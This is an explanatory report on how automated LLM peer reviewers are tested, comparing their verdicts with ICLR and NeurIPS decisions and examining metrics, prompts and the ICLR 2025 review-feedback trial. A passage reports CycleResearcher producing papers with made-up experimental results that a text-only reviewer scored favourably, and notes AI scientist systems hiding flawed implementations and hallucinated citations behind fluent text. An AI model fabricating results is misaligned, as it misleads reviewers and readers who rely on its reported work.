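# Automated reviewers and the Agents4Science 2025 conference as tests of AI peer review

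## What does it mean to test an AI peer reviewer?

Peer review is the practice of having independent experts examine research before a journal or conference publishes it. Until recently, people did all of the reviewing and writing, but large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do some of both. An *AI scientist system* is software that uses LLMs to propose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper with little human help. An *automated reviewer* is an LLM-based program that reads a paper and returns comments, scores and usually an accept-or-reject verdict. Testing how well an automated reviewer works requires something to compare it with, and the obvious candidate is the record of human reviewers' decisions, which is large and public but not very reliable.

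### How a machine learning conference reviews a paper

Most tests of automated reviewers use machine learning papers, which researchers publish mainly at conferences. Two of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Both run their reviewing on OpenReview, an online platform where authors upload papers and reviewers post reviews. ICLR (2026) reported that its 2026 conference received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, and accepted 5,355 papers (27.4%).

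Authors submit an anonymous paper with about nine pages of main text. Typically, three or four anonymous reviewers each write an assessment and give a score. NeurIPS currently uses an overall scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), with separate scores for quality, clarity, significance and originality. The authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the replies and may change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and discussion and writes a meta-review, which summarises the judgement and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs and program chairs make standards more consistent across area chairs and decide the hard cases. Scores inform the decision but do not determine it. NeurIPS organisers told area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle*, a notice about the 2026 conference, that their judgement "largely determines our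 program".

A test of an AI reviewer needs rejected papers as much as accepted ones, so researchers often use ICLR, which publishes the reviews of all submissions, including rejected and withdrawn papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if their authors agree. Because ICLR's reviews are public, an LLM's training data may include a paper, its reviews and the final decision. A careful test therefore uses papers from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

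### Judging, advising and screening

A conference that "uses AI in peer review" may be doing any of several things, and they need different tests.

An automated reviewer can judge a paper by giving a verdict or score that someone then acts on. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which has a built-in reviewer of this kind to grade the papers it writes. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference, used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. For reviewers used this way, the natural question is whether their verdicts are any good.

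An LLM can also advise the people who judge papers. AAAI, another large AI conference, attached one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 edition. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) explains that these reviews carried no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. ICLR 2025 tried a review-feedback agent, a program that comments on a human reviewer's review but does not judge the paper. The sensible way to test an adviser is a randomised trial of whether people review better with it than without it. NeurIPS designed such a trial for 2026. For each paper, a participating reviewer works without an LLM, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the review without knowing which condition produced it.

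Screening is a narrower task, in which a program checks all submissions for one particular defect so that people need to look only at the flagged ones. ICLR did this in 2026 for references to publications that do not exist, a common by-product of writing with LLMs. Its system extracted each paper's references and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example over translated titles, so area chairs and then the program chairs checked the flagged references by hand, and at least three people looked at a paper before ICLR rejected it. NeurIPS ran a detector of AI-generated text over the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, and 273 of them (28.2%) got the maximum score. Such a score is evidence about how someone wrote the paper, but hardly about whether the paper is right.

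### The reference problem

The usual way to test an automated reviewer is to run it on old submissions and count how often its verdict matches the conference's. A match does not prove the verdict right, because there is no independent record of which papers were good, and the same conference can reach different decisions on the same paper. The best evidence of this inconsistency comes from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2021 and reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

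They picked 10% of the submissions at random and made a copy of each. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each of these papers, then split these people at random between the two copies. Each copy had a different senior area chair. The committees did not know about the experiment. The authors found out just before the reviews arrived and were told to answer each set separately. At that point, 882 of the papers were still under review, each with two committees.

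The committees split on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. Two committees that accepted papers by lottery at the same average rate of 22.7% would split on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, so reviews, replies and discussion removed about a third of the disagreement that chance would produce. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Rejections were more consistent, since the other committee accepted only 14.9% of rejected papers. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for the two highest honours, a talk or a "spotlight", and had only three in common. An earlier experiment with 166 papers at NeurIPS 2014 had similar results. Its committees split on 43 papers (25.9%), and about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

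Some of this disagreement is mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting such near misses as agreement lowers the share of splits to 16.0%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of split papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and the committees did not really disagree. In other, more serious cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. An automated reviewer that caught such a problem would lose marks on a test that treats acceptance by the committee that missed it as the correct answer.

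The 23.0% is also somewhat uncertain. It counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. But some authors focused on answering only the more favourable set of reviews, which may have made the committees more likely to disagree.

Nobody has run such an experiment at ICLR, where most of the test data come from. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers. Huang used the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, separated the variation between papers from the variation between reviewers of the same paper, and then simulated second committees. The estimate may well be too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the experiment had found 26.6%.

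A conference could make perfectly consistent decisions and still be wrong. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined the 2014 papers and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. Among the accepted papers, they found no correlation between those scores and later citations. Citations are a poor measure of truth, but they are one of the few outside checks available.

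The ICLR record has two smaller problems of its own. First, the public scores are the final ones, so reviewers had already seen each other's opinions and the authors' replies, and authors may have revised the paper. An automated reviewer that reads only the original submission is doing a slightly different task. Second, the reviews are not entirely human-written. Huang cites an estimate that LLMs had substantially modified about 10.6% of the review text at ICLR 2024. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires reviewers who use an LLM to submit their own original assessment alongside the polished one.

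### What the usual measures measure

As a hypothetical example, suppose a conference has accepted 30 of 100 papers and rejected the rest, and three automated reviewers now judge the same papers.

| Reviewer | Accepts, of the 30 accepted papers | Accepts, of the 70 rejected papers | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
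| Strict | 15 | 7 | 50% | 10% | 78% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Lenient | 27 | 35 | 10% | 50% | 62% | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of the conference's rejected papers that the reviewer would accept (35 of 70 for the lenient reviewer). The *false rejection rate* is the share of the conference's accepted papers that the reviewer would reject (3 of 30 for the lenient reviewer). "False" here means only that the reviewer disagrees with the conference's decision.

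Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match, is a poor guide when most papers are rejected. The reviewer that rejects everything scores 70%, which beats the lenient reviewer's 62%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of correct verdicts on accepted papers and the share on rejected papers, so that chance gives 0.5. The strict reviewer scores 0.70, the average of 15/30 and 63/70. The lenient reviewer also scores 0.70, the average of 27/30 and 35/70.

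One of these two reviewers would accept 22 papers, and the other would accept 62, more than half of which the conference rejected. Their balanced accuracy is the same because it gives equal weight to the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. This also happens with real data. Lu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.66 for both The AI Scientist's reviewer and the NeurIPS 2021 committees, although the program erred towards acceptance and the humans towards rejection.

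*F1* does not help much here, because it gives the strict and lenient reviewers nearly the same score. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reviewer's acceptances that the conference also accepted) and recall (the share of the conference's acceptances that the reviewer also accepted). This equals twice the number of joint acceptances divided by the sum of both sides' acceptances, which is 30/52 (0.58) for the strict reviewer and 54/92 (0.59) for the lenient one. F1 also depends on the mix of papers. A reviewer that accepts everything gets 0.46 on these 100 papers, but it would get 0.67 on a set of which the conference had accepted half. F1 scores from sets with different acceptance rates are therefore not comparable.

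The remaining two measures use scores as well as verdicts. *AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In Huang's data, a simple model built mainly on the reviewers' average score predicts ICLR's decisions with an AUC of 0.933, so area chairs usually follow the scores closely. *Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between the average final scores of the two NeurIPS 2021 committees was 0.586. Neither measure detects *leniency*, a tendency to score or accept papers above the level of the comparison reviewers. A program that copied the human scores and added two points to each would have a correlation of 1 with them.

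Applying the same test to humans, with one NeurIPS 2021 committee as the reviewer and the other as the reference, gives a false rejection rate of 50.6%, a false acceptance rate of 14.9% and a balanced accuracy of about 0.67. (Lu and colleagues' figure of 0.66 leaves out the withdrawn papers.) "Human level" by this measure is therefore a low standard for an automated reviewer. One that scores higher is not necessarily a better judge. A program that had only learned what reviewers like on average could agree with a committee more often than a second committee does, because it would not share the second committee's random variation.

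### Three standards for a reviewer

All of these measures test how closely an AI reviewer matches human verdicts. This standard is easy to apply because thousands of verdicts already exist, and it suits anyone who wants to predict a conference's decisions. But it doesn't measure whether the reasons match. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, point out that two reviews can make the same recommendation while finding entirely different problems in the paper.

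Kim and colleagues instead judge reviewers by whether they raise correct and important criticisms. They split each review into single criticisms and had experts in the paper's field grade each one. The experts first judged whether the problem existed. If it did, they judged whether it was significant, and if it was at least marginally significant, whether the review gave enough evidence for it. This standard is much closer to what authors want from a review, but applying it takes a lot of expert time. Grading 2,960 criticisms took 45 scientists 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism. The grades also cover only the criticisms a review makes, so a review that makes four sound points but misses a made-up results table can still score well.

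The remaining standard is whether the reviewer detects false results, such as a number that did not come from the experiment in the text, or code that does something other than what the paper describes. Here there can be a right answer. A researcher can plant an error in a published paper and see whether the reviewer finds it, as Biswas and colleagues did to test the AAAI system, or can check a paper against its code and logs. A reviewer that is good at detecting false results may still be poor at matching verdicts, which also depend on how new and interesting a paper seems. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who helped organise Agents4Science, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is strongest on checkable inconsistencies and weaker on novelty and significance.

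Detecting false results matters most when an AI system ran the experiments. ICLR asks reviewers to determine whether the results are correct and scientifically rigorous, but in practice reviewers work from the manuscript. NeurIPS does not require them to read the supplementary material, which contains the code, and ICLR only encourages it. This is tolerable as long as a human author ran the experiments, saw the output and has a reputation to lose. NeurIPS makes authors responsible for everything in the paper, and gives that responsibility as its reason for not allowing LLMs to be authors.

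When an AI scientist system produces a paper, possibly nobody has checked the work behind the manuscript. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in the experiments and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations among the common failures of The AI Scientist. A fluent manuscript can completely hide the first two. Human verdicts are then a poor reference, because the same manuscript could have misled the human reviewers. An automated reviewer could agree with them on every paper and still accept every false result they accepted. A *text-only reviewer*, which sees the manuscript but not the code, data or logs behind it, is no better able to detect these errors than they were. A *code-reading reviewer* can also inspect or run the code and check the saved results, so it has a chance of detecting them.

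## How do the reviewers inside AI scientist systems work, and do they match human decisions?

The best-known automated reviewer is part of The AI Scientist and grades the papers that the rest of the system writes. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the system, said in 2026 that this reviewer "matches human performance" and is "as reliable as human reviewers" at scoring new papers about AI. The evidence is a comparison with ICLR's decisions on ordinary submissions. The reviewer agrees with ICLR about as well as one NeurIPS committee agrees with another, as measured by balanced accuracy. But it accepts far more papers than a committee would, and its results depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

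### The 2024 version

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reviewer built on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones it used, but the 2026 version kept most of its design. Software extracted the raw text from each paper's PDF, so the reviewer saw no figures. Given this text, the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and one sample review, GPT-4o listed strengths and weaknesses and gave several scores and a preliminary verdict. It then reread and revised its review in five rounds of *self-reflection*. The system collected five such reviews (an *ensemble*) and prompted GPT-4o to merge them as an area chair would. Each review cost between $0.25 and $0.50.

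Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. GPT-4o was very strict and rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. They therefore set its verdicts aside and counted a paper as accepted if its overall score was at least 6. A score of 6 meant "weak accept" on the ten-point scale that NeurIPS then used, and was roughly the average score of accepted papers.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
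|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, own verdict | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, threshold of 6 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own verdict | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, threshold of 8 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

With the threshold at 6, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was almost the same as the human figure, and the paper called its F1 of 0.57 "superhuman". But a high F1 means little here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had an F1 of 0.55, also well above the human 0.49, even though its own verdicts accepted every paper that ICLR had accepted and 95% of those that ICLR had rejected. The paper also reports an accuracy of 70%, close to the human 73%, but no single setting had both the high accuracy and the high F1. The 70% came from GPT-4o's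 own verdicts, whose F1 was only 0.37.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included ICLR's decisions on these papers, which would contaminate the comparison. ICLR had published the decisions two years before OpenAI released the model.

### The version published in *Nature*

For the *Nature* paper of March 2026, Lu and colleagues switched to o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. They dropped the sample review and the self-reflection, which made little difference with the new model. The reviewer now works as follows:

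1. Software extracts the text of the paper from its PDF.
2. A short prompt tells o4-mini that it is an AI researcher reviewing for "a prestigious ML venue" (ML is machine learning). The model also receives the NeurIPS guidelines, the review form and the text of the paper.
3. The model returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and a preliminary verdict. It also scores soundness, presentation and contribution, and gives an overall score from 1 to 10.
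4. The system repeats this until it has five reviews. All five come from the same model and the same prompt, and they differ only because an LLM's output is partly random.
5. A new prompt tells o4-mini that it is an area chair and should be "critical and cautious", find consensus and respect all the reviewers' opinions. The model then writes a meta-review with the final verdict. This prompt contains the five reviews and the guidelines but not the paper, so the model cannot check a criticism against the text at this stage.

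The AI Scientist's reviewer reads only the text of a paper. It does not use the code or experiment logs, though the system has them for each paper it writes, and it does not search the literature. Lu and colleagues explain that they wanted a fair comparison with human reviewers, who also usually work from the final paper.

Five reviews from one model are less informative than five reviews from different people. Averaging reduces random variation between the reviews, but it leaves any error that the model makes every time. *APRES* (2026) found that LLM-based reviewers reached different verdicts on the same paper less often than the human committees at NeurIPS had, and that models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, were especially consistent with each other. This consistency is good for reliability, but it means another review from the same model adds little new information.

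Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in o4-mini's training data, and on ICLR 2025 papers, which came after its knowledge cutoff. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | AI reviewer, 2017–2024 | AI reviewer, 2025 | Always reject, 2017–2024 | Always reject, 2025 | Random, 2017–2024 | Random, 2025 |
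|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.17 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
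| False rejection rate | 0.52 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Balanced accuracy was 0.69 before the cutoff and 0.66 after it. Lu and colleagues accept that o4-mini may have memorized some of the older decisions, but the drop is small, and memorization can't have affected the 2025 figure. On samples with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, they found no significant difference between the reviewer's accuracy and the human figure (p = 0.92 for 2025). But with 876 papers on one side and 412 on the other, the true gap could still be about five percentage points in either direction.

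The AUC row adds almost nothing to balanced accuracy. The two differ by at most 0.01 wherever the table gives results for the reviewer or the human committee, as expected if AUC was calculated from accept-or-reject verdicts instead of scores.

### Equal balanced accuracy, different errors

On the 2025 papers, the AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. The corresponding human rates are 17% and 52%, so the balanced accuracy, which weights both error rates equally, is the same.

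ICLR accepted 32% of submissions to its 2025 conference. The table below shows how much the difference matters in practice by applying both sets of error rates to 100 typical submissions, 32 accepted and 68 rejected.

| | AI reviewer | Second human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Papers it accepts | 62 | 27 |
| – that the conference had accepted | 27 | 15 |
| – that the conference had rejected | 35 | 12 |
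| Papers it rejects | 38 | 73 |
| – that the conference had accepted | 5 | 17 |
| – that the conference had rejected | 33 | 56 |

A conference that followed the AI reviewer's decisions would nearly double in size, and more than half of its papers would be ones the human process rejected. Acceptance by the AI reviewer raises the chance that ICLR accepted a paper from 32% to 43%, while acceptance by a second committee raises it to 57%. The AI reviewer's rejections are more informative than a second committee's, lowering the chance to 14% rather than 23%.

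The human rates make committees look too strict mostly because conferences reject more papers than they accept. In the experiment by Beygelzimer and colleagues, leaving out withdrawn papers, one committee rejected 107 papers that the other accepted and accepted 96 that the other rejected. These counts are similar because both committees accepted about the same share of papers, but the 107 are a much larger fraction of the papers the other committee accepted than the 96 are of those it rejected. The AI reviewer's errors in the example are lopsided even as counts, with 35 false acceptances and 5 false rejections.

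The mix of papers also explains most of the AI reviewer's apparent lead in F1 (0.67 against 0.49), which Lu and colleagues report as statistically significant. Rejecting every paper would have been correct for 56% of the 2025 test papers, so ICLR must have accepted the other 44%. In the human comparison, the reference committee had accepted only 27%. If the AI reviewer and the human committee kept their error rates on a set with 32% accepted papers, their F1 scores would be 0.57 and 0.52.

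The human figures come from comparing two committees' decisions on NeurIPS 2021 papers, while the AI figures come from comparing a program's decisions with one committee's on ICLR papers. Lu and colleagues say the comparison is inexact but defend it as the only one possible with existing data. If ICLR's decisions are more consistent than those of NeurIPS 2021, a second ICLR committee would score above 0.66 and the AI reviewer would fall short of it. Huang's simulations of second ICLR committees show no sign of a large difference.

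### The threshold is a choice

The AI reviewer's leniency depends on its prompt, even when the model is still o4-mini. While developing the reviewer, Lu and colleagues tested the effect of adding one instruction to the prompt, using a single review per paper. With the basic prompt, the false acceptance rate was 0.45 and the false rejection rate was 0.15. An instruction to accept when uncertain changed these rates to 0.88 and 0.00, and an instruction to reject when uncertain changed them to 0.18 and 0.41.

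The reviewer looks better with the stricter prompt than in the published results. At ICLR 2025's acceptance rate, it would accept about 31 of 100 papers, almost the same number as the conference, including about 12 that the conference had rejected. Its false acceptance rate is about the same as the human rate, and its false rejection rate is lower. However, these rates are uncertain by about 0.1 and come from papers that o4-mini might have seen in training. Lu and colleagues kept the basic prompt because they didn't consider the improvement from either instruction meaningful. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.72 to 0.73, though plain accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.74.

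Moving the threshold works well when there is a known acceptance rate to aim for, as at a conference. A batch of AI-written papers has no such rate, so the number that pass depends on where someone sets the threshold. With its default prompt, the reviewer rated all three papers that The AI Scientist submitted to an ICLR workshop below the threshold, but it rated one of them above it when the prompt was adjusted to workshop standards.

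Changing the model has an even larger effect. In the same development tests, the false acceptance rate was 0.03 with GPT-4o and 0.74 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *GUIDE* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) ran the 2024 reviewer with other models on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2025, of which the conference had accepted 31.9%. The reviewer accepted 17.1% of the papers with GPT-4.1-nano, a very small OpenAI model, 69.2% with QwQ-32B and 85.4% with DeepSeek-R1 (both open Chinese models). With GPT-4o-mini, it tended to reject every paper.

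It is not clear that a different threshold would have helped these versions. Liu and colleagues don't report balanced accuracy, but their figures imply about 0.49 with GPT-4.1-nano, 0.50 with QwQ-32B and 0.54 with DeepSeek-R1, so at the default threshold the verdicts were little or no better than chance. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried five models on another sample from ICLR 2025. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 61%, while rejecting every paper would have scored 69%. Both groups were comparing The AI Scientist's reviewer with their own systems, so they had little reason to tune it. Still, "matches human performance" can only describe one model with one prompt, and anyone who replaces the model needs to test the reviewer again.

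Some developers avoid using an acceptance threshold by testing on pairs of papers. *AI-Researcher* (2025), which describes another AI scientist system, asked its review agent to pick the better paper in each of 32 pairs from ICLR 2021–2023, where one paper had been accepted and the other rejected. This kind of test cannot detect leniency, because a reviewer that would accept both papers can still rank them correctly. With only 32 pairs, a success rate of 75% would also have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

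### Do LLMs agree with people better than people do?

The 2024 paper also compares review scores without using a threshold. For the 500 ICLR 2022 papers, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between the scores of two randomly chosen human reviewers of the same paper, and 0.18 between the LLM's score and the average human score. They concluded that the LLM was closer to the average reviewer than individual reviewers were to each other.

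The comparison is unfair to the humans, because an average is less noisy than a single score. One reviewer may be in a harsh mood or misunderstand the method, but such errors partly cancel out when several reviewers' scores are averaged. Any reviewer with some ability to judge papers will therefore correlate better with an average than with one colleague. A fair comparison would measure how well a single human correlates with the average of the others.

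Lu and colleagues do not report this, but a short calculation gives an estimate. It assumes that all reviewers' scores have the same variance, σ², and that every pair of reviewers has the same correlation, r. Then:

- The covariance between one reviewer's score and the average of k others is rσ².
- The variance of that average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.
- Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

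With r = 0.14 and three other reviewers, this is 0.14 × √(3/1.28), or about 0.21. With two others it is 0.19, and with four it is 0.23. We would therefore expect a human to agree with the average slightly better than the LLM did, at 0.18. If that 0.18 refers to an average of three people, the same formula implies that the LLM's correlation with any one of them would be about 0.12, compared with 0.14 between two people. The formula doesn't account for the LLM's advantage of having a score that already combined five reviews.

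None of these differences is reliable, because a correlation measured on 500 papers has a margin of error of about 0.09. Both the LLM and a human reviewer agree rather poorly with the average, and the sample is too small to tell which agrees better.

### Reviewers trained on past reviews

The AI Scientist's reviewer is a general-purpose LLM with instructions. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead *fine-tuned* a model, which means they trained it further on examples of the task. They trained Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, on the human reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers. The resulting model, CycleReviewer, simulates a panel of reviewers. It writes their reviews in order from harshest to most favourable, then adds a senior reviewer's decision. The paper's score is the panel's average.

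Fine-tuning helped a lot with verdicts. On 782 other papers from the same conference, CycleReviewer matched 74% of ICLR's decisions, while prompted GPT-4o matched 53%. Individual human reviewers matched 75%, but they had an advantage because their own scores had influenced the decisions.

The paper's main claim, which is about scores, has the same noise problem as the correlations. Weng and colleagues set aside one human reviewer per paper, treated the average of the others' scores as the true score, and measured how far the human's score and CycleReviewer's score were from it. According to the abstract, CycleReviewer's mean absolute error was 26.89% lower than the human reviewers', but the difference calculated from the results table (0.92 against 1.16) is 21%. By the same calculation, its mean squared error was 39% lower.

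But a program could beat the human on this test without reading the paper, by giving every paper the average score of all submissions. Under the assumptions above, with two other reviewers per paper, its mean squared error would be 56% lower than the human's if r is 0.14, and 38% lower if r is 0.3. A single human score is a poor predictor of an average because it reflects one person's quirks, and a constant score doesn't have that source of error. CycleReviewer's lower error is therefore not evidence of better judgement.

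Weng and colleagues' use of CycleReviewer gives another reason for caution. They had it score papers by CycleResearcher, an LLM they had trained to write papers with made-up experimental results because running real experiments would have slowed training. CycleReviewer gave papers from the smallest version of CycleResearcher an average score of 5.36, slightly above the 5.24 it gave a sample of human-written preprints. It saw only the text and was not required to check whether the experiments had happened.

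DeepReviewer, by Zhu and colleagues, is a smaller model (14 billion parameters) with more elaborate training data. Human reviews record conclusions but not much of the reasoning behind them, so Zhu and colleagues used other LLMs to write out intermediate steps for 13,378 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. There are three stages:

- **Novelty.** An LLM writes three questions about what is new in the paper and turns them into search terms. A search finds about 60 related papers, and a report compares the submission with the ten most relevant.
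- **Review.** An LLM combines the human reviews with the authors' replies and turns the criticisms into concrete suggestions.
- **Reliability.** An LLM looks for evidence in the paper for each comment and assigns a confidence level. Another then writes a new meta-review.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, on the papers together with these steps and the human scores. Users can choose how many steps DeepReviewer carries out. "Fast" mode goes straight to the final evaluation, "standard" mode adds the review and reliability stages, and "best" mode also adds the literature search. The correlation between DeepReviewer's ranking of papers and the human ranking rose modestly, from 0.326 in fast mode to 0.355 in best mode, with almost five times as much text.

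On 634 test papers from ICLR 2025, DeepReviewer matched 68.8% of the conference's decisions. ICLR had rejected 68.9% of these papers, so rejecting every paper would have done just as well. DeepReviewer's rankings are better evidence that it can tell papers apart. Their correlation with the human ranking was 0.40, while The AI Scientist's reviewer reached at most 0.32 with any of the five models that Zhu and colleagues tried. However, DeepReviewer had an advantage because its training papers came from the same conference and year as the test papers.

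A trained reviewer also becomes outdated, because it doesn't benefit from improvements in general-purpose models. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), a new system's reviews beat CycleReviewer's on overall quality more than 99% of the time, but beat those of a prompted reviewer based on Claude 4.5 only 57% of the time.

GUIDE-7B, a small reviewer model that Liu and colleagues trained, predicts a conference's decisions from only part of each paper. It receives the abstract, the claimed contributions, the method and the experimental setup, plus summaries of related papers, but not the results section. Liu and colleagues ranked the 1,000 ICLR 2025 papers by its ratings and counted the top 30% as accepted, so the acceptance rate was fixed in advance. ICLR had accepted 51.3% of that top 30%, which works out to a balanced accuracy of 0.63, close to the 0.66 of both The AI Scientist's reviewer and the human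 committee.

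## Did AI feedback improve human reviews at ICLR 2025?

For its 2025 conference, ICLR introduced an AI agent that read human reviews and privately suggested ways to make the comments clearer. It did not judge papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested whether people reviewed better with the agent's help. The trial covered 44,831 reviews. The agent clearly made more reviewers revise their reviews, and it made the average review slightly longer. The evidence that it made reviews better is weaker, and the trial did not measure whether it helped reviewers find more errors.

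Four of the authors, including James Zou, built the agent, analysed the trial and wrote the paper. Zou, the Agents4Science organiser, was also an associate program chair of ICLR 2025. The figures come from the 2025 preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a journal version in 2026.

### How the agent worked

The agent looked for three faults in a review: vagueness, such as a complaint that a paper lacks novelty without naming the earlier work it resembles; misunderstanding, where a reviewer asked for something already in the paper; and unprofessional language, such as a personal remark about the authors.

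One reviewer, for instance, had written only "How is the performance on Llama?" (Meta's family of open LLMs). The agent replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2-7B and asked whether these answered the question. The reviewer then revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Each piece of feedback went through a chain of five LLM calls, followed by a set of checks:

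1. Two *actors* separately read the review and the text of the paper. Each lists the comments that have one of the three faults and drafts feedback on them. Neither sees the reviewer's scores. Thakkar and colleagues used two actors to get more varied suggestions.
2. An *aggregator* merges the two lists and removes duplicates.
3. A *critic* checks quotations and factual claims against the paper, corrects or deletes wrong feedback, and removes anything superficial or nitpicking.
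4. A *formatter* pairs each remaining suggestion with the comment it refers to.
5. Four *reliability tests*, also run by LLMs, check that the feedback does more than praise the reviewer, that it addresses the reviewer and not the paper's authors, that it adds something to the original comment, and that its format is correct. If it fails any test, the whole chain runs once more. After a second failure, the reviewer gets nothing.

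All five calls used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accepted nearly every paper when Lu and colleagues tried it as a judge. Commenting on the wording of a review is easier than judging a paper. Each run took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

None of the four reliability tests checks whether the feedback is right about the paper, so its accuracy depended on the actors and the critic. Thakkar and colleagues told the actors to point out a misunderstanding only if they were certain and could quote the relevant passage exactly. As a result, the agent rarely pointed out misunderstandings. In nearly half of its suggestions, it asked reviewers to make a concern about the paper's methods more specific.

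Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see it. Reviewers knew that an LLM had written the feedback and were free to ignore it.

### What the randomised comparison shows

Before reviewing began, the organisers randomly split the submissions into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would be eligible for feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The agent posted feedback on 18,946 of the first group. It found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its output for the remaining 829 failed the reliability tests. Together, these 3,521 reviews are 15.7% of the feedback group. (The paper's figure of 7.9% is their share of all reviews in the trial.)

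Only the comparison of the whole feedback group with the control group is randomised. Leaving out the 3,521 reviews removes many of the best-written ones from the feedback group but not the control group. Comparing reviewers who updated their reviews with those who did not is riskier still, because reviewers chose whether to update. For example, those who submitted early were more likely to update, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

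Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Fixing a typo or changing only a score did not count as an update. This is not quite the randomised comparison, because it leaves out 3,521 reviews in the feedback group that received no feedback. Even if reviewers had updated none of those, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group.

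The table gives the other main results. The difference between the control and feedback groups is the causal effect of being selected for feedback. The last two columns split the reviews that received feedback by what the reviewer chose to do.

| Average number of words | Control group | Feedback group | Received feedback, did not update | Received feedback, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length of the review | +7.0 | +21.0 | +2.1 | +80.3 |
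| Length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
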